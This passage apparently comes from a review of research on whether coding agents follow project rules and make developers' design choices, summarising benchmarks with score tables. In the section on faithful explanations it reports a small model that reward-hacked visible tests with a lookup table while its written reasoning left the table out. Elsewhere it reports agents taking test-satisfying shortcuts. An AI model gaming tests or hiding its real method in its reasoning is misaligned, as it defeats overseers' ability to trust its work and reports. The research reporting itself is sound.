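| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6 | 74.9 | 54.6 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6 | 61.7 | 50.7 | 64.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0 | 66.7 | 54.2 | 64.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8 | 9.2 | 20.8 | 46.4 |

GPT-5.5 followed more than half of the rules without being given them. The rules came from reviews of other projects, so it must have relied on the surrounding code or on general good practice, or followed them by chance. Even when the models were given the rules, 221 of their 644 working repairs broke them. Each model made only one attempt per condition, and the two conditions produced different sets of working repairs, so small differences in the table mean little.

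Giving models a rule can also make the rest of the job harder. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) had agents build a web service for publishing articles and comments. The researchers varied the rules about the service's structure but kept its required behavior and the 291 checks the same. With all the rules in force, the agents had to divide the code into four layers that could depend on each other only in a fixed order, use a particular database, and access it through a particular library. For the eight combinations of agent and model that did reasonably well without these rules, the share of checks passed fell by an average of 30 percentage points.

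The agents hardly ever broke the rules, though. A program that broke one scored zero, but without this penalty scores would still have dropped by 28 points on average. Of 194 failed runs by one agent with Qwen3-Coder-Next, only about 1% failed mainly because of a broken rule. Much more often, the agent used the required structure but made mistakes elsewhere, such as in database queries or login handling.

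Part of this drop has little to do with conventions, because working with a real database is harder than storing data in the simplest way. Requiring PostgreSQL lowered results by about 19 points, compared with 9 for the layers. The check on the layers was also fairly shallow. It covered only whether the four layers were present and which parts of the code imported which others, so a program could pass with many responsibilities in the wrong layer.

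Dente and colleagues also removed features from existing versions of the service and asked agents to put them back. These versions were already divided into layers and used PostgreSQL and a database library, so the agents had to work out the rules from the code. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 50% to 55% of attempts, depending on the agent software, and the other models in 13% to 48%. However, the researchers can't say how much of the difficulty came from the rules.

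### Learning the rules from a project's history

People who join a project usually learn its rules by working on it and having others correct them. Agents normally can't, because they start from scratch in each session, as Goedecke complained. In *Learning to Commit*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) let an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 practise on a project's past changes and keep notes for later.

For each past change, the agent reads a description of the task and writes its own patch without seeing the human one. It then compares which files the two patches change, which of the project's functions they use, how they solve the problem and how their code is written. Finally, it adds new lessons to its notes and corrects or removes old ones.

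The researchers used 24 past changes for practice and 7 later ones as a test, all from one internal repository of software for reinforcement learning. One of their measures was file overlap. If A is the set of files that the agent changed and B is the set that the human developer changed, the overlap is

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For example, if the agent changes three files, the developer changes three, and two are the same, the overlap is 2/4, or 50%.

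The agent either worked through the practice changes one at a time, keeping a single set of notes, or worked on them separately and merged the notes afterwards. For each test task, it used either the notes from all the practice changes or only those from changes of the same kind, which gave four setups in total.

| How the agent practised | Overlap with notes | Overlap without notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
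| One at a time, all changes | 80% | 61% |
| Separately, same kind only | 80% | 68% |
| Separately, all changes | 81% | 72% |
| One at a time, same kind only | 71% | 71% |

Averaged over all four conditions, the notes raised the overlap from 68% to 78%. The gain ranged from 0 to 19 points, but some of that range is due to chance. An agent without notes isn't affected by how the other agent practised, so its scores in the last column should differ only by chance, and they varied by 11 points. The 19-point gain is therefore probably due in part to an unlucky run without notes.

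Even that could depend heavily on one task, because there were seven test tasks and one going from no overlap to complete overlap raises the average by 14 points. This happened with a bug involving random numbers shared between concurrent processes. The agent with notes fixed the right file, while the agent without them edited an unrelated module.

The notes seem to have helped more with where code belongs than with how it looks. Li and colleagues had two language models compare patches from the second condition in the table with the developer's. The judges preferred the agent with notes for its logic, by 50% to 25%, but the agent without notes for its code style, by 38% to 27%. We would expect the opposite from an agent that had picked up only surface habits. But seven tasks is a very small sample, and resemblance to the developer's patch is an imperfect measure of whether a patch follows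 the project's rules.

### Not knowing a rule and not applying it

The experiments that gave models the rules offer a rough way to separate ignorance from failure to apply a rule. Let V₀ be the violation rate when the model doesn't have the rule and V₁ the rate when it does. The proportion of violations that disappears is

(V₀ − V₁) / V₀

| Benchmark and model | V₀ (%) | V₁ (%) | Proportion that disappears |
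| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Shield, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.2 | 30.8 | 17% |
| SWE-Shield, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.9 | 35.3 | 12% |
| SWE-Gate, GPT-5.5 | 45.4 | 29.5 | 35% |
| SWE-Gate, GPT-5.4-mini | 49.3 | 35.8 | 27% |
| SWE-Gate, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.8 | 35.6 | 22% |
| SWE-Gate, GPT-4o-mini | 79.2 | 53.6 | 32% |

On these figures, between about a tenth and a third of the violations occur because the model doesn't know the rule. Most violations remain after it has read the rule. The SWE-Gate figures are more reliable because the SWE-Shield ones depend on judges who make mistakes. The SWE-Shield agents were also revising patches they had already written, which may have made them less likely to change the design.

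Some rules are harder for models to apply than others. Agents nearly always seem to follow an instruction to use uv, which specifies both the action and the tool. He and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 also did fairly well with rules about distinguishing a missing value from an empty one, which it followed in 81.6% of its working repairs. It followed only 63.0% of the rules that required a repair to cover more than the case in the bug report, and 62.5% of those about releasing resources such as open files. To follow either kind of rule, a model has to work out for itself which other parts of the program the rule affects.

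Some of these failures are oversights. With ContextCov's checks, the proportion of violations fell by almost two-thirds, from 33.0% to 11.7%, although the agents learned no new rules. Naur's group B made a similar mistake when it overlooked facilities described in its own documentation.

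## Whether models make the design choices developers made

A project's rules don't settle every design decision. No rule required the clinic's developers to build their database module. Their program wrote to the database from many places, and they decided this was a problem and chose one of several ways to fix it.

A model could help with such a decision in three ways. It might recognise the better design among several alternatives. It might carry out a design a developer has already chosen, by moving every write into the module as instructed. Or it might choose the module on its own, given only the scattered code and a request to tidy it up. Models from 2025 and early 2026 could often recognise or carry out a design, but they seldom chose the developers' design on their own.

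### A hundred large refactorings

*CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) compares how well agents carry out a design with how well they choose one. The researchers collected 100 refactorings (changes to a program's structure that keep its behaviour the same) from 87 open-source projects in six programming languages. Developers had edited an average of 92 files and 2,605 lines in each refactoring. Each agent started from the code before the refactoring. The researchers deleted the project's history and cut off internet access so that the agent could not look up what the developers had done. Deleting the history also removed any reasons recorded in earlier commits.

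Every refactoring became two tasks. In one, the agent received about 1,900 characters of instructions describing the change and why it was worth making. In the other, it received only a focus area of about 38 characters, such as "Improve internal organization and naming".

To score the results, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write rules that a program could check automatically. Some rules describe a pattern that the developers introduced, and others describe a pattern that they eliminated. Each task has about 18 rules of the first kind and 63 of the second. The alignment of a patch is

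A = PASS × (rules met / all rules)

where PASS is 1 if the patch does no worse on the project's tests than the original code and the developers' version, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the clinic's refactoring produced 4 rules for patterns to add, such as calls to `save_appointment`, and 16 for patterns to remove, such as database commands in the booking pages. An agent instead creates a separate storage module for each kind of record. It removes 12 of the old patterns and adds none of the new ones, so its alignment is 12/20, or 60%, if the tests pass. If it breaks a test, it scores 0. An agent that left the database code alone and reorganised the calendar would also score 0, no matter how much it improved the calendar.

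These are the average alignment scores, as percentages:

| Model | Detailed instructions | Focus area only | Focus area, plan first | Focus area, best of five plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.6 | 7.9 | 15.1 | 20.6 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 34.4 | 7.2 | 9.8 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.1 | 6.2 | 10.7 | 10.1 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 30.5 | 7.0 | 3.4 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 10.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

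For the last column, the model wrote five plans. A judging model that had the full description of the developers' refactoring picked the plan closest to it, and the first model carried out that plan. Even with this help, GPT-5.2 scored less than a third of its score with instructions.

Planning nearly doubled GPT-5.2's score, and one reason may be that it led the agent to change more code. GPT-5.2 changed an average of 632 lines without a plan and 1,672 with one, excluding things like comments and configuration. The developers changed 1,954. So some of the low scores came from changing too little code rather than from choosing the wrong design.

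The leaderboard on LogicStar's *CodeTaste* page lists only these five models, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* has newer results for carrying out refactorings. Its 70 expert-written tasks each specify a restructuring, such as moving the code that deletes a custom domain into its own function. Claude Fable 5 completed 54.8% of them, Claude Opus 4.7 48.6% and GPT-5.5 44.8%. On a subset of 30 tasks, Anthropic's Opus models improved from under 20% to 45% in eight months. A common mistake was copying code to its new place without deleting the original. Nobody seems to have published similar results over time for the choices models make unprompted, so we don't know whether those have improved as quickly.

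### What the agents did instead

Thillen and colleagues read a sample of the patches that GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote when given only a focus area. They describe four kinds of failure: fixating on a conspicuous detail, finding a workaround, running search-and-replace commands that left the project broken, and working on a different part of the program than the developers did.

The first kind occurred in Mockito, a Java testing library. The developers had divided one large package (a group of related classes) into five and renamed several classes. When asked to improve "internal organization and naming", both agents corrected misspelt class names but didn't change the packages. They met at most 1% of the rules.

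The developers of Amazon's command-line tool for its cloud services replaced an outside library, which their tests used to create mock objects, with the version built into Python. They edited 178 test files to do this. GPT-5.2 edited none of them and instead added a small file that made the old import statements load the new library. This works, but the next developer to read the tests will think they still use the old library. The agents that wrote the C compiler took similar shortcuts when they built in what their tests needed.

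Other low scores are harder to blame on the agents. The focus area for Bytebase, a database tool, was "Refactor routing system". The developers had tidied up page names in the code that runs in the browser, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reorganised the routing on the server. It scored 0, but a person could not have told from those three words which routing to work on.

A low score can also hide a good deal of agreement. When the judge chose among GPT-5.2's plans for Mockito, the agent created all five of the developers' packages. It still met only 22.5% of the rules because it had not renamed the classes. (Mockito's code has been public for many years, so the model may have remembered the later structure.)

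Both agents did well on gqlgen, a Go project where the focus area was "Modernize type declarations across the codebase". Go had introduced `any` as a shorter name for `interface{}`, and the developers had switched to it everywhere. GPT-5.2 did exactly the same, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met 93% of the rules. This task only required an agent to reproduce a convention that the whole Go community shares, unlike the Mockito developers' five packages, which were a decision about one particular program.

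### Whether another developer would have agreed

The alignment score measures agreement with one team's decision. Another good developer might have made a different one, and Thillen and colleagues did not test how often two developers agree. They acknowledge that the score doesn't capture every valid refactoring and that they can't predict its realistic upper limit. We have some reason to think it is well below 100%. In METR's experiment, maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted, and reviewers in different projects have asked for opposite changes to improve readability.

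Some of the disagreement comes from rules that enforce arbitrary choices, such as the exact name of a new class. The researchers used another language model to filter out such rules, but when a human expert checked a sample, 5 of the 19 rules that the filter had kept were still arbitrary. Only rules for patterns to add went through this check, and they make up 22% of the total. If the sample is typical, arbitrary rules of this kind are about 6% of all rules, far too few to explain a fall from 69.6% to 7.9%.

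Ordinary disagreement between competent developers probably doesn't fully explain the rest of the fall. Suppose that each focus area allows k equally sensible refactorings, and that a model picks one at random and carries it out as well as it carries out instructions. GPT-5.2's score after planning would then be 69.6%/k. It was 15.1%, so k would be about 4.6. Five different plans would nearly always include the developers' choice, and the judge should have brought the score close to 69.6%. The score rose only to 20.6%, although the judge was imperfect (in a check, it chose the better of two plans about 71% of the time).

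So the tasks can't all be like that. The results fit better if a few tasks have an obvious answer, as with gqlgen, and many others have so many possible answers that five attempts hardly help. Alternatively, the model's plans may all leave out something that developers would have considered. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving the same focus areas to experienced contributors who hadn't seen the refactoring. If the contributors matched the original developers 20% of the time, GPT-5.2's choices would look normal, but a 60% match would mean the model is missing something that people who know the project share.

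The workarounds need no such baseline. It's hard to imagine many maintainers choosing to keep 178 outdated import statements.

### Whether stronger models choose more like developers

Thillen and colleagues note that the models rank similarly here and on other coding benchmarks. They think this suggests that general training already captures some human preferences about refactoring.

The evidence for this is thin. When the models had only a focus area and no plan, the one statistically significant difference in alignment was between GPT-5.2 and Qwen3. Alignment also mixes choice with execution, since a model that chooses the developers' refactoring but makes a mess of it gets a low score. A rough way to separate them is to ignore the tests and divide the share of rules a model met with only a focus area by the share it met with full instructions:

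| Model | Rules met with instructions (%) | Rules met with focus area only (%) | Second as a share of the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.0 | 10.6 | 12% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 70.4 | 9.7 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.0 | 12.0 | 18% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 62.8 | 11.1 | 18% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 36.4 | 6.5 | 18% |

GPT-5.2 has the lowest figure in the last column, but it should have the highest if models that are better at refactoring also choose more like developers. The differences could easily be chance. The results with five plans fit the researchers' suggestion better, with shares of 29% for GPT-5.2, 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19% for Qwen3. A stronger model may include the developers' choice among its plans without preferring it.

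After planning, all five models also removed the patterns that developers had removed more often than they introduced the ones developers had introduced, although the difference was tiny for MiniMax M2.7. GPT-5.2 met 17.2% of the rules for removing patterns and 11.2% of the rules for introducing them. This would be expected if models match developers' choices about what to replace in a program more often than their choices about what to replace it with, though an agent can also remove a pattern by accident while doing something else.

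### Recognising a design

Programmers often judge a design by its cohesion, which is how closely the parts of a module belong together, and its coupling, which is how much modules depend on each other. If the clinic's database module also formatted letters to patients, it would have low cohesion. If the billing page used commands that work only with the current database, it would be tightly coupled to that database. Developers usually want high cohesion and loose coupling because these make a program easier to change.

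Saad, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Interns or Senior Engineers*, tested how well models recognise coupling and cohesion. They took code from 210 Java projects and made it worse. To increase coupling, they changed classes that receive the objects they depend on from outside so that those classes create specific objects themselves. To reduce cohesion, they moved methods from unrelated classes into a class that had a single purpose. They then varied how much help the model got and how much irrelevant code surrounded the problem.

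With the most help, the model only had to say whether two named classes were tightly coupled. With less, it received one class and had to find the classes it was coupled to. With none, it had to find every tightly coupled pair itself. These are F1 scores for three of the five models:

| Model | Confirm a named pair | Find the partners of a named class | Find all pairs | Find all pairs among the most irrelevant classes |
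| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.21 |

The models could evidently recognize tight coupling, but often failed to find it on their own. The DeepSeek models' reasoning suggests that they didn't search thoroughly. When looking for all the coupled pairs among many irrelevant classes, the 70B model mentioned only about 61% of the classes it had been given. Twenty classes form 190 possible pairs, and the models seem to have stopped before checking them all. Their failure to find coupling is therefore little evidence of whether they understand it.

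The high scores in the first column don't show much understanding either. The researchers removed the body of every method except the constructor, the code that sets up an object. Tight coupling therefore appeared as a line in which one class creates or requests another by name, which a model can spot from how the code looks.

Cohesion gave a similar result. Adding more unrelated methods made almost no difference when the model had to say whether two methods belonged together. When it had to sort all the methods in a class into groups, the 70B model's score fell from 0.44 to 0.25. (The score is 1 for a perfect grouping and about 0 for a random one.)

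Unlike most studies in this area, this one has a human baseline, from seven developers and researchers who did some of the same tasks. They were about as good as the best models at confirming coupled pairs. In the hardest setting, they did better than the best model at finding all the pairs (0.48 compared with 0.38) and at grouping methods (0.70 compared with 0.42). Like the models, they did much worse when they had to find coupling among irrelevant classes. All five models were small or inexpensive, and larger ones would probably search more thoroughly.

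In an earlier study, *Do Code LLMs Understand Design Patterns?*, Pan, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could recognise whole designs. A design pattern is a standard arrangement of classes with a name that programmers know, such as Singleton, which ensures that a program has only one object of a certain class. They took files from 48 Java and Python repositories that used 12 of these patterns. The best models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, named the right pattern for 26 of 67 files (38.8%), compared with about 8% for guessing.

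The models too often identified code as Singleton or Factory, two very common patterns. They had particular trouble with Facade, which gives other code a simple way to use something complicated. The clinic's database module is roughly a Facade, but nothing in the form of its code shows this, because a Facade is defined by the purpose it serves for the rest of the program.

Pan and colleagues also removed functions and asked the models to rewrite them, sometimes naming the pattern. GPT-4o's functions were 54% similar to the originals when the prompt didn't name the pattern and 33% similar when it did. Perhaps the name led the model to write a textbook version of the pattern instead of following the surrounding code to the project's own version. These models are now at least two generations old, and similarity to the original is a poor measure of whether a function fits a pattern.

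### Choosing a structure while adding a feature

Developers make most design choices in the middle of other work, such as when they add a feature and have to decide where it goes. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 21 small C++ projects for *Needle in the Repo* to test such choices. Each request describes what the program should do without mentioning structure. Hidden tests check the behaviour, and a second hidden check looks for the structure the researchers consider maintainable.

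In one task, the program already has code that reads and validates search filters. The model has to let users type a filter on one line, such as `status=open, priority=3`. It can convert the line into the existing form and pass it to that code, or it can write a second set of validation code that developers will have to keep consistent with the first. None of the 23 setups, each a model working either as an agent or through direct requests, passed this task.

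The average setup passed 36.2% of the tasks. The best two, agents running GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, passed 57.1%. Setups passed 53.5% of tasks with a single change, but only 20.6% of those with several changes in a row. They did worst at keeping modules from depending on things they don't need, succeeding in only 2 of 46 attempts.

These figures make the models' design choices look worse than they were. Of 483 attempts, 175 passed both checks, 64 passed the tests but had the wrong structure, and the other 244 failed the tests or didn't compile. So 73% of the working programs had the structure the researchers wanted. The models couldn't compile or run anything, which must have caused many of the ordinary failures. Bad design may have caused some of them too, because in the longer tasks each change builds on the model's own earlier code. As with SWE-Shield, the 64 working programs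 with the wrong structure show that tests can't replace a check on design.

Whether a model's design choice is wrong depends on the task. One task asks for a function that adds two whole numbers, and later for the same function to handle three other types of number. According to the paper's text, 17 of the 23 setups wrote a separate one-line definition for each type (a table in the paper gives 13). The structural check requires one general definition for all four types, which is tidier and makes a fifth easier to add. But C++'s standard library has separate versions of `abs` for different types of number, so a model that writes separate definitions is following an accepted convention.

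The researchers present their projects as a diagnostic tool, not a sample of ordinary programming. They designed the tasks to offer a tempting shortcut, and each of the nine categories has only two or three tasks.

### Designing a small program from scratch

A model that starts a new program has to choose the program's entire structure. In *Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?*, Zhang, Wen and Tempero (2026) compared models with postgraduate students on an assignment from a software maintainability course, which was to write the board game Kalah in Java. In Kalah, two players move seeds around a board with twelve small pits, called houses, and two large ones, called stores.

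The researchers used 93 student projects from 2021, before coding assistants were common, and 57 from 2024. They had GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro write the game 90 times for each of three prompts. The first prompt gave no design advice, the second gave one sentence of it, and the third gave several specific principles. They compared only programs that passed all 19 tests.

Object-oriented programmers usually give each important thing in the problem its own class. The researchers identified six candidates: board, game, player, pit, house and store. The typical student project had classes for five of them in 2021 and four in 2024. Even with the most specific advice, which was to organise the program around the concepts in the requirements, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro typically wrote classes for three, and Gemini 3.1 Pro for two. The house had its own class in 78% of the 2021 projects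 and in none of GPT-5.4's programs.

The models' programs were generally shorter than the students' projects, and those by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also had fewer code smells (signs of poor design that a tool can detect). But the largest class held between 41% and 52% of the code in the models' programs, compared with 31% in the typical 2021 student project.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models oversimplify, but that may be too harsh for a program this small. A house only has to hold a number of seeds, so a list of numbers can represent the houses without a class. The students were taking a course that taught them to design for maintenance, so their extra classes may show what they thought the lecturers wanted. To find out who chose better, the study would have had to change the rules of the game and see whose programs were easier to adapt, as Parnas did on paper with his two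 designs.

The models could produce more structure than they did by default. With no design advice, the typical Gemini 3.1 Pro program was a single class. One sentence asking for a clear object-oriented design raised this to two, and adding specific design principles raised it to four. GPT-5.4 went from four classes to six with the one sentence, and the principles added none. *From What to How* (He, Chen and Cao, 2026) reports a compatible result for older models. When asked directly for a diagram of the classes a program needed, the models identified the classes quite accurately, with F1 scores of up to 0.85, but had more trouble working out what each class should do and how the classes should relate.

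On many measures, the 2024 students' designs fell between the 2021 students' designs and the models' designs. This may be because students adopted suggestions from coding assistants, but the researchers don't know which students used one, and the two classes may have differed in other ways.

### How long agents' code lasts

If agents make worse design choices than people, developers should have to undo more of them. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, tracked the functions and classes that pull requests added to public projects. They used 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents and 6,618 by people, nearly all from the first seven months of 2025. The functions and classes that developers or agents later removed had lasted a median of 3 days if an agent had added them and 34 days if a person had.

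These medians cover only the code that was removed, so they don't mean that most of the agents' code disappeared within a week. Only 7.3% of the functions and classes that agents added were removed, compared with 4.1% of those that people added. The great majority of both were still there when the data ended.

Pham and Ghaleb suggest that the difference reflects the kind of work. Agents did more documentation and testing, which projects revise often. In their example, an agent's pull request about documentation added a function that another pull request removed two days later.

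The short observation period probably matters too. About two-thirds of the agents' pull requests came from OpenAI's Codex, released in spring 2025. The data end in July, so they cannot include a Codex function that was removed after six months. This shortens the median for agents even if their code is just as durable. Projects that use agents heavily may also change faster, whoever writes the code.

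Early removal doesn't always mean a decision was bad. A developer might ask an agent for a quick version, learn something from it and replace it the next day. The researchers found functions by searching for patterns in the text of each change, so renaming a function would probably count as removing it. A fairer comparison would match agents' and people's functions by project and type of task, follow both for the same number of months, and record why each function was removed.

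## Whether models' choices follow the reasons for a rule

Models from 2023 and 2024 could already give good reasons for many design decisions, but this doesn't show that their choices depend on those reasons. A model could explain the clinic's rule well and still write the bulk import the wrong way. Much less is known about models' choices, because nobody seems to have published a test on code that changes the reason for a rule and keeps everything else the same.

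### Judging two versions of the same code

In *High Agreement, Shallow Reasoning*, Amorim, Fortunato and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Scout on 146 pairs of Java code from before and after a refactoring. In 84 pairs, a developer had moved part of a method into a new method, and in the other 62, a developer had renamed a variable. The models had to say which version was clearer and easier to maintain, or call it a tie, and give their reasons.

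GPT-5 mini preferred the refactored version in 91.8% of pairs and Llama 4 Scout in 82.9%. Amorim and colleagues describe this as agreement with human reviewers, but the reviewers never chose between the two versions. Their labels come from a dataset that Nunes, Sharma and Figueiredo describe in *MaRV*, in which two people judged whether each pair was an example of the named refactoring. Amorim and colleagues kept the pairs where both people said yes and always counted the refactored version as the human choice, so a program that always answered "the second one" would have scored 100%. The developer who made the change presumably did prefer it, so the figures are still some evidence that the models agree with developers.

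The two models also agreed with each other less than it seems. They gave the same verdict on 115 pairs, or 78.8%, but both chose the refactored version so often that they would have agreed on about 76.6% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, so κ is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Amorim and colleagues report a kappa of 0.73, but the value calculated from their table of verdicts is about 0.09. GPT-5 mini did not prefer the refactored version in 12 pairs and Llama 4 Scout did not in 25, but only four pairs were common to both. If both models were responding to the same strengths and weaknesses in the code, we would expect more overlap.

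The researchers read the justifications in the 33 pairs where at least one model had not chosen the refactored version. They attributed 13 of these to missing context. In the game Terasology, the models praised a new method although it exposed an internal constant of the graphics library to other code. In 10 pairs, a model had concluded too much from a small part of the code. GPT-5 mini rejected one refactoring because the new method might "lose functionality", although the method only gathered repeated checks in one place. In eight, the models had relied on neatness. Llama, for example, preferred one version because its formatting looked cleaner. The other two involved misreadings of the prompt or similar errors.

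Amorim and colleagues conclude that the models often reached the right answer by shallow rules of thumb. They may be right, but they did not examine the justifications for the 113 pairs where both models chose the refactored version. The models also had only the two pieces of code, without the commit message or the rest of the program, and a person given the same code would have missed the context too. The cases about neatness are better evidence of shallow reasoning, since some of those versions contained duplicated logic that a careful reader could have noticed.

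### Finding reasons for a decision

Zhou and colleagues tested whether models could supply the reasons for a decision that somebody had already made. They collected 100 architecture problems from GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, all posted after the models' training data ended. Each came with the decision that people had settled on and their arguments for it. Five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B, received the problem and the decision and wrote a rationale. The researchers then counted how many arguments matched:

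precision = matching arguments / all the model's arguments

recall = matching arguments / all the experts' arguments

| Method | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | 0.278 | 0.627 |
| Request to weigh advantages and disadvantages step by step | 0.237 | 0.684 |
| Five cooperating agents with web search | 0.267 | 0.715 |

The models found roughly two-thirds of the experts' arguments, which is good for models of that age. Their precision could not have been high, because they gave an average of 455 arguments in response to the plain request, while the experts gave only 198, or about two per problem. Even a model that gave 455 arguments and matched all of the experts' would have had a precision of only 198/455, or 0.44.

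An argument can be correct even if no expert mentioned it, because people who answer questions on Stack Overflow tend to give the reasons that persuaded them and leave out others. The researchers judged about 90% of the arguments that no expert had mentioned to be "helpful", meaning correct but perhaps not the most important reason. They considered only 2% to 3% of all the arguments misleading. One misleading argument was that running parts of a program as separate processes would use resources more efficiently, with no mention of the overhead of passing data between them.

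However, a helpful argument can lead to the wrong code. A judge would rightly call replaceability a helpful argument for a module like the clinic's, even if the team has the module only because of the audit. Zhou and colleagues measured whether models can find good reasons for a decision, but someone working on the clinic's code needs to know which of those reasons the team would act on.

The models were also given the decision in advance, so they only had to defend it. With the plain request, only 16% of their rationales discussed any weakness. A useful test would be to ask models to defend the alternatives that the experts rejected too. If those rationales were just as good, the models' arguments would be little help in choosing between designs.

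### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it gives the considerations that determined the choice. A sensible explanation can still be unfaithful.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) includes a coding experiment with Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for passing tests it could see, and it often cheated by writing a lookup table of those tests' inputs and expected outputs. Such a table has no answers for other inputs, so hidden tests exposed the cheating. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's written reasoning often described generic debugging and didn't mention the table. Three modified training methods made the model mention the table more often but didn't necessarily stop the cheating.

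This result shows that a model can write plausible programming reasons that have little to do with how it produced its code. The model was small and the setting rewarded cheating, so we can't infer how often larger coding agents do the same.

Reading a model's reasoning more carefully would not always show why it wrote the code it did. In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) gave 100 programming tasks to six models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and had 21 people evaluate the models' reasoning. The most common problem was incomplete reasoning. A rater can notice a missing step, but can't tell from the text whether the steps that are there led to the code.

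Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, point out that humans and language models are both unreliable at introspection. Asking people how their vision works, for example, would reveal little about what happens between the eye and the brain. Developers also tidy up their reasons after making a decision, as Parnas and Clements advised, though a tidied reason can still guide what they do next.

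To learn what models have learned, whether a reason affects their next choice matters more than whether it caused a past one. This requires testing their choices instead of relying on their explanations.

### Changing the reason and keeping the request

A contrast case tests choices directly. For the clinic's bulk import, researchers would give a model identically worded requests in two copies of the project that differ only in whether the database keeps its own complete log. They would run the pair twice, first documenting the audit as the reason for the rule, then documenting the need to keep the database replaceable instead.

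Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts at each version and uses the fast bulk import this often:

| Reason in the documents | Only the module keeps a log | Database keeps its own log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audit | 2 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Replaceable database | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

When the database keeps a log, the agent uses the bulk import 70 percentage points more often if the rule is there for the audit, and 5 points more often if the rule is there to keep the database replaceable. The 65-point difference measures how far the agent's choice follows the reason, without requiring the agent to explain itself. An agent that ignored the reason would score about zero, whatever its habits.

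### What agents take from existing code

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, used a similar method on code, but they varied examples and instructions instead of reasons. They ran 5,625 trials with agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. In most trials, the agent worked on a small program for managing projects and their tasks, and had to add a way to fetch a single task. The researchers looked at six choices, such as whether to return the task's ID as a number or as text. Hidden tests accepted either form.

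When the program contained no similar code, all four agents preferred the same form for each of the six choices, in 359 of 360 trials. When all the existing code used the opposite form, they followed it, again in 359 of 360 trials. (The request told them to follow the existing conventions, though it didn't say what these were.)

The researchers then varied how many files used one of the two forms:

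| Existing files that used the form | Trials in which the agent adopted it |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0 of 360 |
| One of the three task files | 74 of 359 |
| Two of the three task files | 175 of 360 |
| All three task files | 347 of 360 |
| All three project files, but no task files | 13 of 360 |
| All six | 359 of 360 |

This is strong evidence that 2026 models adapt to a project's conventions and give much more weight to code for the same kind of record. In 22 of 45 trials on the ID question where some project files disagreed with the task files, Claude Sonnet 4.6 discussed the conflict and then followed the task files, so it had not simply overlooked the project files.

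GPT-6 Sol's choice also depended on which task files returned text IDs. It returned text IDs in none of 15 trials when the files for creating and updating tasks did, but in all 15 when the files for updating and listing tasks did. Perhaps it treated listing tasks as the best example for fetching one, since both only read data, but the experiment can't show why.

Models used the opposite form from the existing code in 59 of 60 trials when given a written instruction to do so, and in 38 of 60 when given only a code example. In four open-source projects, adding a rule to the instruction file raised the number of successes from 0 to 117 out of 120.

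None of these instructions needed to give a reason. One told the agent to return task IDs as text and said that this took precedence over the existing code. Most of the six choices are fairly arbitrary in Lewis's sense, like the choice between `save_` and `store_`. The main reason to follow the existing form was consistency, which applied whenever the existing code agreed on one. An agent that understood this reason would usually have written the same code as one that copied the nearest file, so the trials can't distinguish between them, as with the clinic's ordinary database writes.

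### Rules that no longer serve their purpose

The best experiments on the reasons for rules come from outside programming. Nunes and colleagues used short stories in which a rule's wording and its purpose could conflict. In one, an apartment bans shoes to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes breaks the rule as worded but leaves the floor clean, while a barefoot visitor with filthy feet follows the wording but dirties the floor.

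In the first study, 115 people and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, rated on a seven-point scale whether someone in a story had broken a rule. Some stories were already online, and the researchers wrote others after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised people's answers to the new ones. The rule's wording and purpose both affected every model's ratings. In the new stories, violating the purpose raised the models' average ratings by 2.4 to 3.2 points, and violating the wording raised them by 2.6 to 3.5. People and models both gave the wording somewhat less weight in the new stories than in the old ones, which the researchers had not expected.

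A second study used newer, cheaper models such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and changed the instructions and the order of the scale. The models' ratings still usually correlated at about 0.9 with people's average ratings.

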